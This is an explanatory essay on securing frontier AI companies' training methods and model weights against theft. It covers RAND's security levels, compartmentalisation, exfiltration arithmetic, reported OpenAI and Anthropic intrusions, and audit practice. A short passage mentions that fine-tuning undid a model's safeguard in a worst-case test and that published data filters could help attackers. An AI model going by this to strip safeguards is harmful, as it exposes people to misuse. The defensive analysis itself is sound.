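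In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted developers to protect their methods first, starting immediately, and to have strong protection for weights ready by the time models approached human-level ability. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China, but that researchers were then inventing methods, such as new uses of reinforcement learning and artificial training data, that developers would use in every later model.

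He estimated that better methods make training about 3.2 times as efficient each year (half an order of magnitude), and that improvements after training add more. A two-year lead in methods would therefore be worth ten times the compute, and a four-year lead a hundred times. He also argued that American policy was inconsistent, because export controls on chips had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers, at great expense to American investors, while American laboratories were leaking methods worth just as much.

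However, a restriction on chips can keep working for as long as governments enforce it, while the threefold advantage from a method shrinks as other researchers find it or something better. Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure also depends on a two-year lead, but most measured lags are about four to seven months. At 3.2-fold a year, a lead that short is worth only 1.5 to 2 times the compute, even if methods account for the whole lead.

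Aschenbrenner, who predicted that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months, could answer that the lags are short because the secrets leak. But DeepSeek built its reasoning model with an algorithm it had published before OpenAI released o1-preview, so tighter security at OpenAI would probably have made little difference unless the company had also kept its product off the market.

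His argument is stronger for insights that rivals are unlikely to find themselves, as in his example of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to help sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured the same property incorrectly and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project had no published figure to check this against and pursued heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. The Germans also had far less money and industrial support than the Americans, so one unpublished measurement may not deserve so much credit, but the example still shows that even a result that can be stated in one sentence can be worth keeping secret.

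Aschenbrenner thinks laboratories can keep such secrets because probably only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He points to quantitative trading firms, which protect strategies that an employee could explain to a rival in an hour. Limiting a secret to so few people would greatly reduce the risk of a leak. But many trading firms also bind departing staff with long non-compete clauses, which companies in California cannot do.

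### When AI speeds up AI research

Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China could steal the weights of a model that can do AI research, just as such models are about to speed up progress dramatically. China could then catch up from far behind.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, bases his timetable on this kind of change. He wants weights to be safe from the most determined state attackers by the time AI makes AI research ten times as fast, and wants the same protection for methods soon afterwards. By "safe" he means that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. He also wants developers to stop intruders from using models on company servers, because a foreign government could use that access for weapons research without stealing anything.

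Faster research makes methods more worth protecting. At ten times the usual speed, a developer would make five years of ordinary progress in six months. Rivals working at the old speed would be unlikely to rediscover its methods for years, so the secrets would stay valuable much longer. But the tenfold speedup could apply only to the researchers' work. Greenblatt accepts that full protection against states might matter less if a shortage of chips for experiments still held back overall progress.

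One sceptic, who used to work in formal security, replied that no measures could protect a file in regular use against such an operation for two years. A company that tried would have to isolate itself so thoroughly that it could barely function. The sceptic would rather companies prepared to limit the harm after a theft, but doubts that they will do that either, because they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

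### Terrorists and rival superpowers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, also think it implausible to keep out the most capable states. They want developers to protect both weights and research ideas, which they consider core information, from well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Stronger security could take years and drive away much of the workforce, they say, because Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance.

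They think that publicly releasing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them. After a release, anyone could have the model, including terrorists, who are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology. This usefully corrects the debate about theft, since protecting a dangerous model's weights from thieves is pointless if the developer publishes them.

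Their tolerance of spying between superpowers also rests on deterrence. They expect each superpower to hold back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI projects. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that this deterrence requires security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see and interfere with each other's progress.

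Aschenbrenner argues for resisting state theft as well, because it could shorten a developer's lead. A developer with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making a powerful model safe, but one with a lead of one or two months could not. He also points out that Russia, Iran and North Korea have capable hackers. A state that steals a model may guard it badly, so terrorists could end up with a copy too.

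### Where the next pound should go

All of these positions support protecting the weights of a model with a dangerous capability from criminals, terrorists and disgruntled staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a newsletter article, estimates that leading AI companies are at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, which is designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not stronger attackers. If so, the companies are close to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend and well short of what Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt want. That would also be an improvement on 2024, when Aschenbrenner wrote that even Google DeepMind admitted to being at the bottom of its own scale.

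A developer may get more from its next pound by spending it on protecting methods, even if weights matter more overall. Barnett and Scher think security for methods is probably more neglected than security for weights. Restricting who can read a training recipe is cheap, while protecting weights against states is extremely expensive. A company that guards its weights well but lets hundreds of employees read its recipes in a chat channel should restrict access to the recipes first.

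### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows research because fewer people can work on each problem. Brundage thinks a company could not accept measures that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor, though most measures are much less disruptive than that. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were sharply divided over measures that would disrupt daily work. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security had drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the disruption to a particular organisation.

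Aschenbrenner argues that a country does better at 90% of its research speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. His comparison assumes that rivals would otherwise get everything at once. A 10% slowdown sets a developer back 1.2 months of progress a year, so for a developer that wants to keep its lead, slowing down is worthwhile only if the leaks this prevents would save rivals more time than that. It may not be worthwhile if rivals would soon find most of the methods themselves. A single company that slows down by 10% may also lose to competitors that don't, so Aschenbrenner wants every laboratory to accept the burden. However, a RAND report on governing security at AI companies warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

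Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists outside oversight as an advantage of publishing models, and publishing methods has the same advantage. But a developer can get some scrutiny without publishing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that security concerns should not get in the way of outside evaluations that are critical to safety. It recommends standard levels of access, from "black-box" (usually just the model's answers) to "white-box" (its inner workings as well). A developer could let vetted evaluators read its training methods on similar terms, though they would probably miss some flaws that a whole field of researchers would find.

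The third drawback of secrecy is that it could concentrate power. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and decide its values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, says in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that proprietary AI poses much greater short-term dangers to society than the misuse of open-source systems. He is talking about models, and publishing methods would do less to spread power, because a university with a threefold better method still can't afford to train a leading model. But publication could help a third or fourth company stay competitive, which would make it harder for one company to dominate.

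A closer race has dangers too. A central concern of Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is that competitors trying to build advanced AI first may accept greater risks of catastrophe to save time. Secrecy could give the leader more time, but that helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. Bostrom considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but finds the longer-term effects complex.

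### Sharing safety work and withholding the rest

Publishing a dangerous idea can help defenders as well as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine which side gains more. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders because the software's maker can fix it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same about their own work. The balance depends partly on whether attackers would have found the idea anyway and whether an adequate defence is possible.

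One compromise is to publish safety methods and withhold methods that make models more capable. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for present and future generations. Barnett and Scher say governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of especially risky methods, and suggest studying existing laws. The American Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing an invention, and the "born secret" doctrine treats some nuclear information as classified from the moment someone produces it.

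The two kinds of method are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model much better at following instructions. Reinforcement learning can also undo a safeguard, as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss showed.

Other safety work has similar problems. An attacker can use a published rule for filtering dangerous documents out of training data to identify which documents to put back. Someone could also use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better. A developer therefore needs to consider what recipients could do with a method, even if it is described as safety work.

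### Five questions about one insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share. They say that a decision must consider the harm an insight could enable, the chance that others will discover it independently, the competition, and the pace and direction of AI development. A developer could turn these factors into five questions:

1. Who could use the insight, given the compute, data and skill it requires?
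2. What harm could they do with it that they can't do already?
3. How soon would others find it anyway?
4. Who would benefit if the developer published it?
5. What would hiding it cost in slower work, lost scrutiny and benefits forgone?

The answer to the third question largely determines how much time security can buy. Suppose rivals would take R months on average to find the insight themselves, and the developer would take L months on average to leak it. If each event is equally likely in any month and neither affects the other, the insight stays secret for an average of

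1 / (1/R + 1/L)

months. Better security can increase L but does nothing to R. If R is 6 and L is 12, the secret lasts four months on average, and even perfect security would extend that only to six. If R is 36 and L is still 12, it lasts nine months, and perfect security would extend that to 36. Strict protection is therefore most valuable for methods that rivals are unlikely to find. The formula is only a rough guide, because rediscovery becomes more likely as a field advances, and a leak to one company is much less serious than a leak to everyone.

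A developer that is unsure whether to publish something should usually wait, because it can't undo publication. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) warns that it is very hard to stop malicious actors or the public from using powerful weights or critical insights once they have them. The developer should also set a date to reconsider, because the delay may otherwise become permanent out of habit.

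A developer can also disclose a method only in part. It can share the method with selected companies, evaluators or government agencies, or publish the general finding without the code or data. But just knowing that something works can help rivals, as it probably did with GPT-3.

### Three invented examples

The table applies the five questions to a new training method, a piece of scaffolding and a safeguard. The answers are rough judgements that a real developer would have to replace with its own.

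| Question | Method that makes training three times as efficient | Scaffolding that makes open-weight models better at attacking networks | Safeguard that survives fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it? | Developers with large amounts of compute | Anyone who can rent suitable servers | Any developer that trains or adapts models |
| What harm could they do? | Reach any capability sooner, dangerous or not | Break into networks | Little, unless it also improves the model or helps attackers |
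| How soon would others find it? | In about a year | Perhaps within months | Unknown |
| Who would benefit from publication? | Smaller developers and academic researchers | Defenders testing their own networks | People at risk from misuse of other developers' models |
| What would hiding it cost? | Slower work for dozens of researchers | Little, since few people need it | Other models would lack the safeguard |
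| Decision | Withhold for up to a year, with moderate security | Withhold with strict security, and help defenders first | Publish after testing, without any dangerous data |

A company would probably keep the threefold method secret for commercial reasons, so it mainly has to decide how much to spend on security. Suppose rivals would take 12 months on average to find the method themselves, and it would also take 12 months on average to leak. The secret would then last six months on average, and security that halved the rate of leaks would extend that to only eight. Two extra months could justify restricting access to the code and monitoring large downloads, but not moving the researchers to an isolated building.

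The company should spend more to protect a training method if it knows of a hostile state with nearly enough compute to reach a dangerous capability by public methods, because a leak could let that state reach it with the compute it has. After a year the method would have lost most of its commercial value, and publishing it would help smaller developers and let outsiders check the work.

Suppose a small scaffolding program raises an open-weight model's success rate in a simulated network attack from 10% to 50%. If the program leaked, criminals could use it immediately, without training the model further, and nobody could recall the model. Many people experiment with scaffolding, so secrecy might last only a few months. The developer should use that time to give the program to government agencies and companies that defend important networks, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers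 exploit them. Until they have done so, the developer should keep the program on a few servers and guard it as strictly as the weights of a model with similar hacking ability. It should also not boast about the result, because that would encourage others to look for the technique.

If the program instead helped people make biological weapons, defenders could fix fewer weaknesses in a few months. Giving them early access would therefore do less good, and the developer would have a stronger case for keeping the program secret until somebody else published it.

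Delaying publication of the safeguard can also do permanent damage, so the usual advice to wait when in doubt does not suit it. Other developers would meanwhile release open-weight models without it, and nobody could add it to copies already downloaded. The developer should first test whether publication would help attackers. But a safeguard that fails once people know how it works would be of little use in an open-weight model anyway, because anyone with the weights could experiment until they found a way round it. If the safeguard depends on a collection of dangerous documents, the developer should keep those private, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

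The developer should also check whether the safeguard makes models more capable. If it made training three times as efficient, and the developer couldn't separate that effect from the safety benefit, the arguments for publishing and for waiting would both apply. The developer could share the technique immediately with the few companies that train comparable models, on condition that they keep it secret, and publish it a year later. Most of the risky models would then get the safeguard before training became cheaper for everyone. But the developer would be giving its closest competitors a threefold gain, and few companies would do that unless those competitors had agreed to do the same.

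## Protecting methods and weights, and checking that it is done

A developer that wants to protect both its weights and its methods should start with the weights, because they are easier to guard and much of the work also protects the methods. Strong logins, prompt software updates and network monitoring keep intruders out of the servers that hold the model and the accounts and laptops that hold the research.

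### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND (2024) describes five weight security levels (WSL), each of which should stop attackers of the corresponding grade, from OC1 to OC5. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | What the level adds for weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, with encryption where practical | Not specified |
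| WSL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Storage only on servers, and a log of every sensitive use | Not specified |
| WSL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, restricted interfaces and approval by several people | 2 |
| WSL4 | State groups in standard operations | Isolated storage, a hardware limit on output and encryption during use | 4 |
| WSL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | A network cut off from the outside world, except for models in production use | 8 |

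The first step is to move all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems, because a single forgotten copy on a less secure machine can undo all the other precautions.

The second is to reduce the number of people who can reach the file. At WSL3, even authorised staff work with the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have authorisation. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A well-designed interface makes the number less important, because it lets hundreds of people use the model while very few can copy it.

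The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which WSL4 requires where it is available. The chip protects the weights even while the model is running, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer can't read them. They saw this as the next big step for weight security, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND concluded at the time that nobody could yet achieve WSL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

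### Slowing the file down

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. The time a thief needs is:

time = parameters × bits per parameter / transfer rate

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or about one terabyte. A thief would need 22 hours to copy it at 100 megabits a second, as mentioned earlier, but about 93 days if the developer limits the connection to 1 megabit a second.

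A thief could halve the transfer time to 46 days by compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. Ten connections, each with the same limit, would carry the original file in just over nine days, so the limit has to apply to all outgoing traffic together. The limit also does little good unless someone is watching for intruders, because an undetected one could wait 93 days. RAND points out that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

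The experts disagreed strongly about these bandwidth limits. Some thought they would be an extremely useful defence and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. Who is right may depend on who uses the model. A limit of one megabit a second allows roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for about 600 people to receive 50 tokens a second each. That is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot, and raising the limit would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

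Such a limit is useless for protecting methods. A page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, which the slower connection would carry in a fortieth of a second. Even a training pipeline with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, would take only about 16 seconds. To make the single page take a day to send, the developer would have to slow the connection to about 0.3 bits a second, and an employee could still photograph the page with a phone. Protecting a method therefore depends mainly on controlling who sees it.

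### ISL1 and ISL2: good habits

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL) to match the same five grades of attacker. They illustrate the levels with Dr. Chen, the fictional researcher who asked how a training recipe depends on the data, and whose colleague replied by pasting the whole recipe into a busy chat channel.

ISL1 is meant to stop amateurs. It adds little to the corresponding level for weights, because basic security is much the same for both assets. The developer keeps experimental models off the public internet, switches off macros (small programs inside office documents, which attackers often misuse) and installs software that detects intrusions. Staff hardly notice these measures. Dr. Chen now uses an encrypted company chat system that keeps a record, but she can still open the other team's repository and read the whole recipe, as can anyone who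 steals any employee's password.

ISL2 is meant to protect against capable, opportunistic hackers. The developer encrypts every device that stores sensitive methods, manages staff phones and laptops centrally, and forbids staff to send methods through personal email or unapproved apps. It also follows a set procedure when staff leave and limits training its models on confidential research. Most importantly, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.

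Dr. Chen can no longer open the repository. Her request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. She waits perhaps a few hours longer, and a hacker who takes over her account gets the summary instead of the recipe. But this protection depends largely on managers' judgement, and a team leader in a hurry could still send the full recipe.

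This level is probably the best value of the five for most companies. Its measures are cheap and familiar, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already have them.

### ISL3: formal compartments

ISL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The developer sorts its methods into documented compartments and gives each compartment a meaningless codeword and a list of people allowed access. The login system enforces the list. Other software looks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden large increase in an employee's downloads, and blocks attempts to send sensitive files outside the company.

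Under these measures, staff can't use their own laptops for research or plug in USB drives, and the company may stop them copying text into unapproved programs. They have to clear their desks, undergo background checks when they join, and accept occasional spot checks. These rules are demanding but not unusual. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare them with what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do.

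In the example, the recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE and Dr. Chen works in SUMMIT. The person responsible for ALPINE authorises a transfer, and a researcher with access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. One alert means little, but a spy who asked for material from one compartment after another would set off a noticeable series of them.

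This kind of summary can't protect some insights. DeepMind's 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and data was a statement of how efficiency depends on data. If Dr. Chen had asked about that, a useful answer would have given away the secret. The person who approves a transfer therefore has to understand the research well enough to recognise when a summary would reveal the valuable insight.

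Compartments limit the damage from a leak more than they reduce the chance of one. Suppose 100 people know a whole method, and each has a 98% chance of keeping quiet, as in the earlier illustration. The chance of at least one leak is 87%. If the developer divides the method among ten groups of ten, that chance stays the same, but each group can leak only a tenth of the method. Each group has an 18% chance of leaking, and the chance that all ten leak is about one in 24 million.

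That tiny number holds only if the groups leak independently, and they would not if one intruder took over a login system that served all ten. The two highest levels deal with this by separating the compartments' keys, and eventually their staff and suppliers.

### ISL4: a different way of working

At ISL4, the opponent is a leading state hacking group or intelligence agency in one of its standard operations. Each compartment has its own encryption keys. The operating system tracks sensitive files and anything copied from them, and each person's copy of important data carries a different hidden mark. The developer may also give people slightly altered versions of a training recipe, so that if one appears elsewhere, the developer can tell who received that version.

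Two people in ALPINE must now approve Dr. Chen's request. Her summary carries a mark that identifies her, and any document she bases on it is under the same restrictions. An intruder with complete control of SUMMIT's servers would learn nothing about ALPINE beyond what was in the summaries ALPINE had sent.

The burden extends well beyond computer security. Staff may work remotely only from a few approved locations, need permission for foreign travel, and must disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them. The company reviews their publications and searches staff when they leave secure areas. It forbids Wi-Fi where people work on sensitive methods and bans coding assistants that send data to an outside supplier. People with powerful access have to take holidays, because a colleague who covers for them may notice something wrong.

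ISL4 also includes soundproof rooms, privacy screens and shielding against radio signals. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that some of these measures were necessary or worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it knew best. The bug that OpenAI found in its conference room supports the intelligence experts on one point, since a secure network does not stop a microphone. But it is weak evidence for radio shielding, because the device was a recorder that someone with access to the building allegedly planted.

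### ISL5: isolated buildings

ISL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that such a system could "plausibly" stop most of them. Researchers in the most sensitive compartments work in separate, shielded buildings with no connection to outside networks, and can't discuss their work anywhere else. They belong to one compartment at a time and may face a waiting period before moving to another. Different compartments buy equipment from different suppliers, so a tampered chip is less likely to affect all of them.

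Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who can handle the request but may not see technical details. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary together, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. She might wait days for an answer that once took a minute. The example doesn't cover follow-up questions, which are almost certain to come up in research.

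Some staff might have to live on or near the site, and the company might restrict their travel. The company would also limit the most sensitive methods to people with a security clearance or an equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues' objection that strict security would drive away much of the workforce is most serious here. These measures together are especially awkward for AI research, because improvements often come from someone who understands several parts of the system at once.

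A developer can't introduce these measures in an emergency, because constructing and accrediting a secure building may take years, and vetting staff and suppliers also takes a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need ISL3 or higher within several years to start preparing their buildings, vetting and supply chains now. A company can do this without committing itself to the full restrictions.

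### Choosing different levels for the two assets

Each insight level builds on the corresponding weight level because the weights reveal some techniques and because the same weaknesses endanger both insights and weights. An intruder with an administrator's password can look for research documents as easily as model files, and a codeword system won't stop them.

A developer that chose WSL4 and ISL2, as in the example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, would keep the model on isolated servers with a hardware limit on output, while the training recipe might be on an encrypted laptop in a researcher's home. A state that wanted the recipe could probably get it. This could still be a sensible choice if the model is dangerous and rivals would soon discover the recipe anyway, but a poor one if the recipe would remain secret for years and a hostile state had nearly enough compute to use it.

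The burden on staff is another reason for a gap between the two levels. Isolating a weights file mostly affects the engineers who run the servers and a few researchers, whereas protecting methods restricts what all research staff may read, say and carry. Moving from ISL3 to ISL4 is therefore much harder to justify for a company's methods as a whole than for one or two exceptional insights. A company could keep most of its research at ISL2 or ISL3 and put those few insights in a stricter compartment, but it has to recognise them before the details spread through its chat channels.

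The benchmarks are much less certain for the top levels than for the bottom ones. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, for both weights and methods, but they disagreed widely about what it takes to stop states. In RAND's interviews, some thought WSL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some specialists would therefore dispute a company's claim to have reached level 4 even if every measure were in place.

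### What OpenAI's staff warned about

In November 2026, a Reuters report in The Indian Express cited five people familiar with the matter, who said that some OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. According to these people, some of the employees came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

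Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the chat service Slack.

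Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for new weaknesses.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain all its code, critical details of its models or any model weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The company and one of the five sources also said it had restricted access to sensitive work. Another source said that in August Thibault Sottiaux, an executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto improving its security infrastructure. If so, that is a large investment and a sign that the company thought it had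 a lot to fix.

The two accounts are compatible, because a company can keep its best methods in locked repositories and still leave much useful research in an open one. By the standards of the Dr. Chen example, the practices the staff described resemble ISL1, where any employee could open another team's work, and the restrictions OpenAI describes would bring the company closer to ISL2. Outsiders can't tell how much of its valuable research is restricted. Most of the criticism comes from anonymous sources, and some of it concerns practices that OpenAI says it has changed.

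The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the main repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Hacktron has an interest in publicising its skill, but OpenAI's response makes it unlikely that the firm invented the incident. The incident suggests that a small team of professionals could reach research code from a few ordinary accounts, which is the kind of attack ISL2 is supposed to make less damaging.

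In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the intruders had accessed some business contacts and basic account records, but that does not establish what they read in the channels. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them have ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition was so intense that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

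### What company policies and laws cover

Published promises about AI security mostly concern model weights. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Developers must also report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including the theft of weights if it leads to death or injury. Neither provision mentions training methods, so a company's best methods could leak without the company having to report it under this law.

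New York's RAISE Act had a similar focus when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Its definition of a safety incident included theft or unauthorised release of "the model weights". Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader in places. Companies that sign it promise adequate security for their models and physical infrastructure, to limit the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". But its detailed security goals concern "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights. Some of the measures, such as protection against insiders, would also help to keep methods secret, though that is not one of the code's stated goals.

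Company policies follow the same pattern. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 had a security standard under which the company would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, described security measures as a way to prevent "the exfiltration of model weights", and a later version tied them to RAND's security levels for weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists more general controls, such as giving staff only the access they need and commissioning independent audits. These controls could also protect research code, but the framework has no separate target for methods.

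All of these texts predate RAND's framework for methods, so none of them uses its levels. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to protect their methods even if they haven't publicly promised to. But a promise to protect weights doesn't show whether a company protects its methods. An assessor should find the current version of each policy and look for explicit commitments about source code, research documents or algorithms. If there are none, the assessor should ask the company which level of attacker its methods can withstand and why it chose that level.

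### What an assessor can look for

Many of the most useful signs are mundane, and a company that takes security seriously should be able to produce the evidence quickly.

| What to check | Convincing evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the research code | A current list from the login system that matches the people approved for each project | One repository open to every engineer |
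| Where the weights are | A complete list of copies, and a failed attempt to send out a large dummy file | Nobody knows how many copies exist |
| How people leave | Records of when each person lost access and returned their devices | Accounts that work after the last day |
| How teams share methods | A log that follows a recent request from question to answer | Full recipes in a company-wide chat channel |
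| What internal AI tools can reveal | A test in which an ordinary employee's assistant can't find a restricted document | An assistant that can search everything |
| Who has tested the boundaries | An outside report on each compartment, followed by repairs and a second test | One general test of the company's network |

The first check is probably the most informative. The assessor should get the list of who has access from the system that controls it, because a manager may forget about a contractor or an old group account. The assessor should also compare the number of names with the number of people who use the code in their work. If 400 people can read a training recipe and 30 have opened it in the past three months, the company could probably remove access for most of the others without slowing anyone down.

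Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that when an employee leaves, the company promptly end all digital and physical access, recover its devices, and get confirmation that the person has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts. The company should also remind the person of their continuing duty of confidentiality. An assessor can check the departure records of a random sample of former employees. If the company mishandles one departure in ten, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. These steps can't remove what people remember, so a perfect record is evidence against careless loss of files but little evidence about whether know-how has spread.

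At ISL4, outside testers should try to get from one compartment into another, for instance through a shared database or a badly configured account, and return later to check whether the repairs work. A company that claims only ISL2 does not fall short if it lacks these tests. The benchmarks are not a compliance checklist, since a company may achieve the same protection in another way. But a company that claims to withstand state hackers should be able to show that someone with the right experience has tried to break in.

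Assessors should also talk to staff in private. OpenAI's employees seem to have known about the shared repository for years before the public did. Companies at ISL2 and above should have a way for people to report security problems without fear of punishment, and assessors can check how the company handled a few past reports.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) to describe how much confidence such an assessment deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-1 is the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more access to confidential information and less trust in the company's own statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception at AAL-4, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so for now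 even a good audit is better at finding carelessness than at exposing a company determined to hide something.

Auditing methods creates a risk of its own, because an auditor who examined every compartment would know more of the company's secrets than almost any employee and would become an obvious target for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could also use different testers for different compartments. Much of the work needs no access to the methods, because an assessor doesn't need to read a training recipe to check who can open it.

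Audit results go out of date quickly. A company might pass its audit and the next day give a new team access to the whole repository. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. They recommend automatic monitoring for things that change often, such as system settings, and a new review after a major release or a serious incident. For research code, the company could alert the auditor whenever the number of people with access exceeds an agreed limit.
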